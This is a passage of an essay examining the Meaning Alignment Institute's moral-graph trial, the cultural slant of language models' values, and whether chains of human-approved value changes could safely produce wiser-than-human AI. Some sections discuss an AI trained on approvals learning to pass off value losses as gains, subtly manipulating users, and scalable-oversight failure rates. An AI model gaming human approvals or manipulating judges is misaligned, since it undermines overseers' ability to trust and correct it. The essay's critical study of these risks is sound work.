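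A good reason to drop her restriction is that a chatbot could hardly serve both Christians and Muslims if it encouraged Christians in their faith and told Muslims that theirs was false. But this reason is about fairness between users, and it would apply even if she were right about God. Dropping the restriction didn't require anyone to become wiser, and no reader voted on it.

### Does everyone grow up in the same direction?

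The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that moral development follows the same path everywhere. In the 1950s he began asking boys in Chicago about dilemmas such as Heinz's, whose wife is dying and who can't afford the drug that might save her. Kohlberg scored the boys' reasons, not whether they thought Heinz should steal the drug, and eventually described six stages:

1. Avoiding punishment.
2. Serving one's own interests through fair exchange.
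3. Being a good person in the eyes of family and friends.
4. Upholding law and social order.
5. Judging laws by people's rights and by what they could agree to.
6. Following universal principles of justice.

A move from obeying scripture to consulting one's conscience looks roughly like a step from Kohlberg's stage four to his stage five, although he would have wanted to hear the person's reasons first.

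In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies of Kohlberg's stages of moral development from 27 countries. The first four stages appeared almost everywhere. Stage five was rare. Some people reached it in most urban and middle-class samples, but nobody did in the tribal and village samples. Snarey suspected that the scoring was partly to blame. Members of Israeli kibbutzim, for example, sometimes appealed to the equality and happiness of the whole community, and Kohlberg's scoring manual didn't classify such answers well.

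In 2007, John Gibbs, Snarey and two colleagues reviewed 75 studies that used a simpler questionnaire in 23 countries. They again found that people in very different cultures tend to move from self-interest towards concern for trust, care and the needs of society. Their version of the scheme stops at stage four.

By this standard, the woman's own change is easier to defend than the arrow that leads away from her card. She learned to think about how others would feel, and researchers find that kind of growth around the world. The arrow, which goes from adherence to personal growth, belongs to the part of Kohlberg's scheme with the least support outside cities and the middle class.

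Carol Gilligan objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that Kohlberg had built his stages from interviews with boys, and had ranked care for particular people below impartial justice. When Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined 113 studies in 2000, they found a small difference between the sexes, with women's reasoning more focused on care by 0.28 standard deviations. But Gilligan's objection to the ranking doesn't depend on that difference. Someone who gives up an abstract rule to look after a sister may have learned something, even if Kohlberg would have scored the change as a move to a lower stage.

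The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues asked people in Chicago and in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar to judge 39 acts. Brahmin children in Bhubaneswar ranked a son getting a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death among the worst. Shweder concluded that many people's morality includes an ethic of community, about duties and roles, and an ethic of divinity, about sanctity and pollution, as well as the ethic of autonomy that Kohlberg had treated as the most advanced.

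Elliot Turiel and other psychologists replied that the disagreement may be about facts. If eating chicken harms the father's soul, even a Chicagoan who cares only about harm should object to it. I find this convincing for some of Shweder's cases, and it makes the card's omissions look worse. The woman believed that a foetus has a soul, but a card that lists only what a person attends to leaves out that belief. Two people who care equally about protecting life could end up with different cards because they disagree about what counts as a life.

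### The same direction on a map of the world

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a map of countries that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel made from the survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values.

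Two of the trial's three questions touch on topics covered by the survey items used to build the map. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ten of these items, including whether abortion is ever justifiable and whether people put obedience and faith ahead of independence. Someone who thinks children should above all learn obedience and faith counts as more traditional. The arrows from discipline to curiosity and from adherence to personal growth appear to point away from the traditional side of the map. However, the survey's full index also counts determination on the side of independence, so discipline isn't simply the opposite of independence.

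As countries get richer, their people tend to value self-expression more. Inglehart attributes this to people growing up without worrying about survival, which leaves them freer to care about choice. If he is right, the trend is a change in priorities and needn't reflect any moral insight. But societies with different religious histories have kept very different values even while moving in similar directions. Using data from 76 countries, Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev found in 2024 that values had diverged overall since 1981, especially values about tolerance and self-expression, as rich Western countries moved away from the rest.

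The institute replies that the survey has a question on whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith, but none on what faith or science protects in people's lives. The institute expects people would agree much more if they were asked that. This is worth testing, but in the printed interview GPT-4 did ask, and the woman still answered that the Bible is right and other religions are false.

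### Where a slant could come from

The most obvious source of any cultural bias is the sample. The trial matched the American population by age, sex and political affiliation, but not by religion. Americans are also unusual in that they score high on self-expression but are more religious than people in most rich countries. The readers who judged the move away from "Religious Adherence" probably held similar values, because participants received the stories closest to their own cards. If many of them were believers, secular readers can't have imposed the result. But a personal relationship with God is central to much of American Protestantism, and believers elsewhere might give more weight to scripture, clergy or law.

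GPT-4 is another possible source, because it conducted the interviews, chose the pairs and wrote the stories. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the survey's ten questions to 12 language models. Ten models gave enough answers to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in the self-expression half, including four developed in China. A 2024 study by Yan Tao and colleagues similarly found that five of OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, were close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also reports that American values persist in Chinese models.

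A model's exact position means much less. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative, one model moved 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, variation from rewording and chance was larger than the differences between models.

GPT-4's task in the trial was closer to giving advice than to answering a questionnaire. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models for advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users from ten countries. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with local survey answers on the same scale. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers; for Nigeria, the gap was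 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist, perhaps because the models relied on an old stereotype. On whether to challenge a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey answers.

The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because a survey answer about obedience and a paragraph of advice don't really share a scale. Part of the pattern also comes from how the gaps are calculated, since a chatbot that gave everyone identical advice would show its largest gap wherever the survey score was lowest.

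The fiction that models write seems to lean the other way. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. Nearly all had the same plot, in which someone in a small town solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. A model with a simple bias towards independence wouldn't write like this. So we can't infer the slant of the transition stories from models' survey answers, and nobody has measured it directly.

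The slant might come from which moves GPT-4 proposed rather than how it worded them. Suppose it proposed 70 moves towards personal judgment and ten towards duty or tradition, and readers approved 90% of each kind. The graph would have 63 arrows in one direction and nine in the other, even though the readers had no preference between them. Researchers could check for this by counting all the proposed moves, including the rejected ones, if the trial's data contain them.

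A slant could also come from the idea of wisdom. Edelman and colleagues say they constrain only the form of values, but a form can suit some content better than others. The method treats "do what the Bible says" as a rule, and the interviewer looks for some good the rule serves. In the story, one person reflects on their own experience and realises what mattered all along. Someone who thinks wisdom means accepting guidance from God or one's ancestors, especially when it conflicts with one's own feelings, may find that their view has been turned into a card about feelings.

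This bias is real but not overwhelming. Religious people have told stories of personal insight for centuries, and many of those stories end in obedience. The woman told one herself, and readers might well have approved it as a transition story.

### Is convergence evidence of truth?

In *The End of Progress* (2016), the philosopher Amy Allen criticises the idea that modern European values result from a learning process that other societies have yet to complete. She argues that the German social theorists Jürgen Habermas and Axel Honneth rely on this idea to justify their own standards. People who already hold modern values will naturally see the history that produced them as progress. Colonial governments used much the same story to justify ruling people they regarded as backward.

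Allen thinks people can be committed to freedom and equality while admitting that their reasons come from a particular history, and she still hopes for future progress. Her criticism therefore does little to weaken a claim that some parents learned something by switching to curiosity. It is a much stronger objection to the hope of finding the "forward edge" of wisdom, because a graph with a forward edge also has people at the back, and the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card would be one of them.

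In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), Michael Huemer points out that over the past few centuries many societies have abolished slavery, given women the vote, and largely given up torture as a public punishment. These changes concern different issues, but they all fit a liberal outlook that respects individuals as equals and opposes needless coercion. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are true and that people have gradually come to see this. He argues that human genes haven't changed fast enough to explain the shift, and that the quirks of one culture wouldn't explain why so many others moved the same way.

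One objection is that Western countries conquered or traded with most of the world, so the societies didn't reach their conclusions independently. Huemer can answer that the West itself was once illiberal, so its own change still needs explaining. This is fair, but Inglehart's explanation, rising security, could account for the West too. Both explanations could also be true, since people may see moral truths more clearly when they aren't frightened. It is hard to tell from history alone how much each explains.

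Even if Huemer is right, his argument applies to only a small part of the moral graph. The end of slavery is strong evidence for equality, but little evidence about whether a bored ten-year-old needs routine or whether a Christian should put conscience before scripture. A liberal can defend a Christian woman's right to live by the Bible without thinking she would be wiser to read it more loosely.

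### Different values for different lives

Klingefjord and colleagues would reply that the graph doesn't impose one set of values on everyone, because each arrow applies only in a particular context and people's lives differ. The graph also has a separate branch for religious values, and a secular user needn't be sent there.

The contexts the designers quote, such as "when the user is in distress", describe a user's problem, not their way of life. More specific contexts would help. In the context "when the user wants to follow the teaching of their church", "Religious Adherence" might be judged wiser than "Faith-anchored personal growth". But contexts wouldn't satisfy the woman, who didn't think that Christianity was right for Christians and Islam for Muslims. Giving each user the values that suit their own life is itself a liberal solution, so it isn't neutral between her view and its rivals,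 though it may be the fairest one available for a shared chatbot.

Klingefjord and colleagues admit that they don't know how well the process would work in very different cultures, and name Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a worldwide trial with 100 questions instead of three, and was looking for $50,000 to pay for participants and computing. By February 2026 it had not announced a trial in another country in its newsletter, its main outlet for news. Its list of research projects instead includes a large "synthetic" moral graph, and in *Wise AI* Klingefjord describes generating synthetic data as the next step after the work with OpenAI. Synthetic data may be cheaper than interviews, but it increases the language model's influence, which is among the things a foreign trial would help to check.

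### Testing the arrows in other countries

A useful trial would have readers in several countries judge the same pairs of values. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used a similar design, giving people in the United States, Australia, Germany and China the same task about ethical principles for AI, each in a local language. The pairs should include values that may be underrepresented among the American winners. The questionnaire that Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed from data on 25 populations would be a good starting point, because it covers loyalty, authority and purity as well as care and two kinds of fairness.

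Asking GPT-4 to set its stories in Nigeria wouldn't be enough. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) examined children's stories that five models wrote for 193 nationalities. Only 9% to 17% of the vocabulary distinguished one nationality from another, and the rest often repeated the same phrases. In the paper's example, a boy who returns extra change can be Mark with a sandwich or Biren with a samosa. Models also get details wrong. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes a study in which annotators from 71 Indian regions found at least one cultural misrepresentation in 88% of 540 stories.

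Local writers should therefore write some of the stories, in both directions, and different models should write others. The language matters too. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that GPT's Chinese answers put more weight on relationships with others than its English answers did, although *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) disputes how robust such effects are.

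The table shows invented results for the move from "Religious Adherence" to "Faith-anchored personal growth". Each number is the percentage of readers who call this move a gain in wisdom, minus the percentage who say so of the reverse move. In the last column, Nigerian writers tell the story without a moment of private insight. For example, the narrator might change after years of advice from elders.

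| Source of the slant | Americans, GPT stories | Nigerians, GPT stories | Nigerians, local stories | Nigerians, local stories without private insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +30 | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| American readers | +30 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| The language model | +30 | +30 | −20 | −20 |
| Wisdom as personal insight | +30 | +30 | +30 | −20 |

Real results would be messier because the sources can combine. With 100 readers for each percentage, the margin of error on each number would be about 14 points, small enough to detect reversals like these. Testing 12 pairs with readers from the United States and the three countries that Klingefjord and colleagues name would take 24,000 answers, which 8,000 people could provide by judging three stories each.

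Comparing two graphs built like the original one would be much less informative. If 60% of people in both countries would approve of a move, two groups of 15 readers would still disagree a third of the time about whether to draw the arrow. With 101 readers in each group, that would fall to about 4%.

If the arrows did reverse, researchers should ask readers in both countries when each move would be a gain. The answers might reveal a missing context, such as whether a family depends on its church for help, or a factual disagreement, such as whether a foetus has a soul. Researchers should also hold interviews in each country, because if they interview only Americans, readers can choose only from values that Americans thought of. Participants who object to part of their card should be able to attach the objection, so that later readers at least know what the card leaves out.

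## Could chains of approved steps lead to an AI wiser than people?

Participants in the trial could choose only among values that other participants had thought of. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that this limits the graph to wisdom people already have, and that the graph may give poor guidance in situations no human has faced. AI systems already face some of these situations, such as when a chatbot is in conversation with hundreds of millions of people. They write that a human in that position would have "some moral learning to do".

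They hope that an advanced AI could do this learning and add the results to the graph. The AI would propose a new value, explain why it is wiser than an existing one in some context, and ask people to judge the move, as participants did with the move from discipline to curiosity. If people approved, the AI would add the arrow and look for a further step. If people couldn't follow the reasoning, a weaker AI that they can check might judge it for them.

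Suppose millions of parents ask the same chatbot about homework. A mother advising her son never has to consider what would happen if every family took her advice. The AI might propose that it's important to notice when giving the same answer to everyone would make millions of childhoods more alike. Few people have needed that value, but most could see the point of it once somebody explained it.

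Klingefjord and colleagues cite the participants' judgments of the stories and the follow-up survey as evidence that chains of approved steps could lead to an AI wiser than people. But all the values in the trial came from other people, so we can learn little from the results about how participants would judge a value from a system that understands more than they do.

The Meaning Alignment Institute was more cautious in its October 2023 report, which set three conditions: the AI's reasoning must be hard to fake, people must be able to check it, and a series of sound, checkable steps must not lead to a biased or bizarre graph. The 2024 paper repeats the hope in almost the same words but leaves out the conditions.

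### Approving each step or predicting the destination

An older proposal doesn't rely on approvals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and then act on whatever those imagined people agreed on. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Most of us would say Fred really wants box B.

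Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain such a wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before he agreed. At a long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible.

The moral graph only requires people to compare values that are close together, but forty small steps can lead to a value far from the first. If the same people approve all forty, their values may change as they go, and they may approve the last step because they are judging it by their new values, as a convert approves of converting. If new people judge each step, those who approve the fortieth have compared only the last two values, and nobody has endorsed the whole change from the first value to the last.

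Requiring approval can also block progress. Yudkowsky wants the AI to discover which of our normal practices will horrify us later, as slavery did. He suggests that sending children to school might be one. If most readers rejected that step today, the graph would stop there. His method could go further, but people would have to trust a prediction they couldn't check. Klingefjord and colleagues object that this treats people as black boxes, whereas anyone can inspect a graph and trace bad behaviour back to a particular value.

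Yudkowsky saw the danger too. If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, he thinks the AI shouldn't urge us to fill our lives with it. But it should perhaps stop us from destroying the cheesecake we have, because warnings need less certainty than instructions. Later in the same essay, he decided that rules like this might not belong in the AI's initial design, because they could make a flawed design too hard to replace. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page last updated in 2023, he recommends the idea only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets. For anyone less confident, approving each step seems much safer.

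### Reasoning that is hard to fake

The story experiments described earlier address whether people approve any well-told change of values. But even good judges could end up with a bad graph if the AI makes enough bad proposals.

Suppose people approve 80% of gains in wisdom and 20% of losses. If an AI proposes ten gains and 90 losses, people approve eight of the gains and 18 of the losses, so more than two thirds of the new arrows are wrong. If it proposes 50 of each, they approve 40 gains and ten losses, and 80% of the new arrows are right. The quality of the graph therefore depends on the proposals as well as the judges, and people can't tell how good the proposals are by counting approvals.

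Training could make this worse. If a developer rewards the AI for each approval, the AI will tend to learn which losses people mistake for gains. Developers could guard against this by keeping approvals out of the training reward, or by having a second system, whose reward doesn't depend on the result, argue for the opposite move. Asking the same AI to argue both sides would be less reliable, because it could make a weak case for one side to steer the decision. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether an AI is giving someone genuine moral help or subtly manipulating them.

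### Judging a step one couldn't have taken

Checking an idea is often easier than having it. Someone who can't solve a crossword clue can usually see that the answer fits once they're shown it. The value about millions of childhoods is like this, because it points to something that people had overlooked but can recognise.

Other steps would be harder to judge. The AI might claim that a certain way of praising ten-year-olds makes them less willing to admit mistakes at forty. People could follow the argument and still not know whether the prediction was true. People also struggle to notice what an argument leaves out. A patient can understand every line of a doctor's case for a new drug without knowing that it ignores the effect on the kidneys. This is a serious weakness for the moral graph, because people have to judge whether anyone still needs the old value, and the missing consideration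 may be the one the old value addressed.

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that weaker AI systems could help, and cite OpenAI's 2023 research on "weak-to-strong generalisation". The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than its teacher, and with an adjusted training method it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. This was encouraging, but the research tested whether a strong model can learn well from a poor teacher, whereas a judge of moral steps has to catch the strong model's mistakes.

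*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, is closer to the proposal. It studies a chain in which a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The researchers had models of different abilities play four games, each with one side as the overseer, and rated their ability on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, a player with a 400-point advantage should take about 91% of the points. For a 400-point gap between the first overseer and the top system, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in finding a hidden flaw in computer code and 9.4% in a war game. The estimates were lower for stronger systems.

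Debate did best, which is a reason to have one system argue for each new arrow and another argue against it. But oversight still failed about half the time in a game where the researchers knew which side was right, and nobody has a list of correct answers for new moral values.

The Meaning Alignment Institute has proposed a project on this problem, listed in its research plans as not yet funded. The project would test whether a stronger AI can justify new moral values that a weaker one can "understand and endorse". Endorsement alone would be a poor measure, because a weak judge that endorsed everything would score perfectly. Like the trial's readers, the judge would also need to be shown bad values backed by good arguments.

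Researchers could run a version with people now. Experienced hospice nurses could describe ten changes in their own values that they regard as real gains, and ten that beginners often make and later regret. Members of the public would then judge all twenty. If they approved both kinds equally often, we would have little reason to expect them to do better with an AI that was even further ahead of them than the nurses.

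### How errors add up

Even a reliable judge makes mistakes over a long enough chain. If each approval is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a chain of 14 steps contains no mistake is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%.

| Each approval is right | 14 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 87% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

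Mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the same people or the same AI may judge every step. This makes a perfect chain more likely than if they were independent. In the extreme case, the judges have a 95% chance of being right about every step and a 5% chance of being wrong about every step. A chain of any length then has a 95% chance of being sound, but in the other 5% of cases each added step goes further in the wrong direction.

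A mistake needn't be permanent either. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of sending the chain off course, and each later step has a 20% chance of correcting it. After 14 steps the chain is on course about 80% of the time, and the figure stays near 80% however long the chain becomes. If the chance of correction is only 5%, the figure falls towards 50% as the chain gets longer.

So it matters a great deal whether people can still notice the mistake. They have a good chance if the graph keeps the old value, some people still live by it, and the AI shows judges more than the latest pair. If curiosity turned out to leave children unable to finish anything, parents who had kept up some discipline could say so. But some mistakes make themselves harder to correct. A step from hearing both sides of an argument to trusting one's own side would make people less likely to listen to anyone who called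 it a mistake. Retraining the AI after every approval would also make mistakes harder to correct, because a system that had adopted the mistaken value would write the next proposal. Steps that affect how people handle disagreement should therefore need far stronger support than steps about homework.

### When "better" doesn't add up

A chain can go wrong if somebody approves a bad step. Some philosophers think that a chain of good steps can also end somewhere worse than where it started. Klingefjord and colleagues checked a single step and assume that this can't happen. Philosophers call their assumption "transitivity": if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

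The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's thought experiment about a man wearing a device that runs an electric current through his body. The device has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can get $10,000 for moving up one setting, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he prefers to take the money each time. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would rather be poor and back at 0.

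The moral graph could have the same problem. Suppose parents value making sure their child does 60 minutes of homework every evening. An AI proposes 60 changes, each of which shortens the homework by one minute. Nobody can detect any loss of learning between 60 minutes and 59, or between 59 and 58, so at each step parents can truthfully say that they no longer need the old value because the new one seems to do everything it did. After the last step, the child does no homework. The values in the trial differed by much more than this, but a system that can propose thousands of changes could easily propose small ones.

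One reply is that the steps can't all be harmless. If each setting felt exactly like the next, setting 0 would feel exactly like setting 1,000. So some steps must increase the man's pain without his noticing. This seems right, and it suggests that "better" can still be transitive while his judgments about single steps are wrong. But the moral graph consists of judgments about single steps. Showing people the whole chain wouldn't be enough either, because the man can compare all the settings every week before he decides, and he still moves up. Quinn's solution is for him to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it.

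Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, gives an argument that doesn't depend on differences too small to notice. He asks people to choose between a certain pain and a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. A series of these comparisons leads from two years of excruciating torture to a pain no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month over an extremely long life. If the shorter pain is better each time and "better" is transitive, the torture is better than the bites. Temkin has put these questions to thousands of people, and he estimates that more than 95% choose the shorter pain in the first comparison and more than 95% choose the bites over the torture.

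His explanation is that different things may matter in different comparisons. We multiply intensity by duration when two pains are nearly as bad as each other, but not when one is torture and the other is a mosquito bite. He calls this the "essentially comparative" view and contrasts it with the view that each outcome has its own amount of goodness, whatever we compare it with. On that second view, "better than" must be transitive for the same reason that "taller than" is.

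Three values for the homework question could behave in this way:

- With a **fixed routine**, the boy does all his homework and hates it.
- With a **choice of order**, he does most of it and doesn't mind.
- If he **follows his interests**, he does some of it and loves it.

A mother may judge the second wiser than the first, and the third wiser than the second, because in each case her son is happier and little work is lost. But when she compares the third with the first, so much work is lost that it becomes her main concern, and she judges the first wiser. All three comparisons have the same context, "when motivation is an issue", so labelling the arrows with contexts doesn't prevent the loop.

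Klingefjord and colleagues expect loops to reveal struggles over power, but this one could arise in one loving parent's mind. An AI that retrained itself after every approved step might repeat the loop indefinitely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with similarly circular preferences about three computers, who pays a dollar for each trade. After three trades, he has his original computer and $97 of his original $100.

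Philosophers disagree about what such cases prove. Temkin used to conclude that "better than" isn't transitive. He now says only that we must give up either transitivity or one of the judgments about pain, and that each option looks unacceptable. John Broome holds that "better than" is transitive by definition. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that value could depend on the alternatives without making "better than" intransitive.

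The designers don't need to settle the dispute. Even if Broome is right about the word, people's judgments can still form loops, and the graph is built only from those judgments. Temkin points out that we rely on transitivity whenever we choose among seven cars by test-driving two at a time and forgetting the loser. An AI that discarded each old value after an upgrade would rely on it too. It would be safer to keep the old values and ask some readers to compare ones that are far apart in the chain. A chain of 14 steps has 15 values and 105 possible pairs, so the steps leave 91 pairs uncompared. Readers who compared a sample of these, always including the first value and the last, would catch the vanishing homework at once.

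If the long comparison contradicts the short ones, it isn't obvious which to trust. Someone in 1600 might have accepted a series of small arguments for tolerating other religions and still been appalled by full religious freedom. The contradiction is a reason to stop and check whether something was lost at one of the steps, though people may decide that nothing was.

### Would we recognise a bizarre result?

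The institute's third condition has the same problem. To rule out a bizarre graph, somebody has to decide what counts as bizarre, and the only available standard is what people already believe. A strict version of the condition would keep the AI from ever being much wiser than we are, while a loose one would let it talk people into almost anything.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, separates what the AI may conclude from what it may do. Claude can reach unconventional conclusions when it discusses ethics, but Anthropic wants it to keep a strong default toward conventional behavior. If its conclusions seriously conflict with basic values that most people share, Claude should take this as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. Where Claude comes to see further than people do, Anthropic hopes it will use legitimate argument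 to help them see further too.

The drawback of this policy is that a similar system in 1750 could have argued against slavery but would have been expected to keep respecting the customs of slave owners. The policy still seems the better choice while nobody can reliably tell superhuman moral insight from a clever mistake. This is because people can act on a good argument once it has persuaded them, but they may not be able to undo what an AI has done because of a bad one.

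The moral graph could similarly keep arrows that an AI proposed on a separate list. A developer would not train on them until they had survived the long comparisons and the opposing arguments. In the meantime, the AI could use them to give warnings, following Yudkowsky's idea about cheesecake. It might warn a school that a new homework policy could make its pupils more alike, but it would not be allowed to change the policy.

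### What exists so far

Nobody appears to have tested such a chain. The institute's 2023 report suggested hiding parts of a moral graph and having models predict them. That would show whether a model can match human judgments, but not whether people can check a model whose judgments go beyond their own.

In a grant proposal, Klingefjord described the goal as superhuman moral reasoning that people or lesser models can check. The project was to take four to six months and produce a dataset, an open model and a paper, and crowd workers would evaluate the model. The final report on the grant's page says the project's funding came from other sources and gives no results. The institute's undated project list marks its synthetic moral graph, meant for training an open model, as work in progress.

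In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model trained on artificial conversations about harmful, heavy or exploratory questions. For each question, the institute used a chain of prompts to identify what would be important to attend to in that situation and to write a reply that took it into account. The model labels parts of its answers with the consideration behind them. In one example, it labels a sentence about the rush of extreme sports with a consideration about feeling fully alive.

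These labels could help people see which values a reply relies on. But the published description doesn't mention a moral graph, judgments about which value is wiser, or test results. The model seems to have learned to use values in the institute's format, which is a much smaller achievement than finding wiser ones.

Edelman and colleagues describe structured approaches to values, including this one, as "still mostly theoretical". They also ask how AI systems could represent the public legitimately while acting too fast for people to oversee them. Requiring people to approve every step makes that problem harder. If an AI proposed 1,000 arrows a day and 100 people judged each one, that would take 100,000 judgments a day, or more than 33,000 people judging three stories each. Developers would be tempted to hand most of the judging to other AI systems, and people would then be approving those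 systems instead of the steps.
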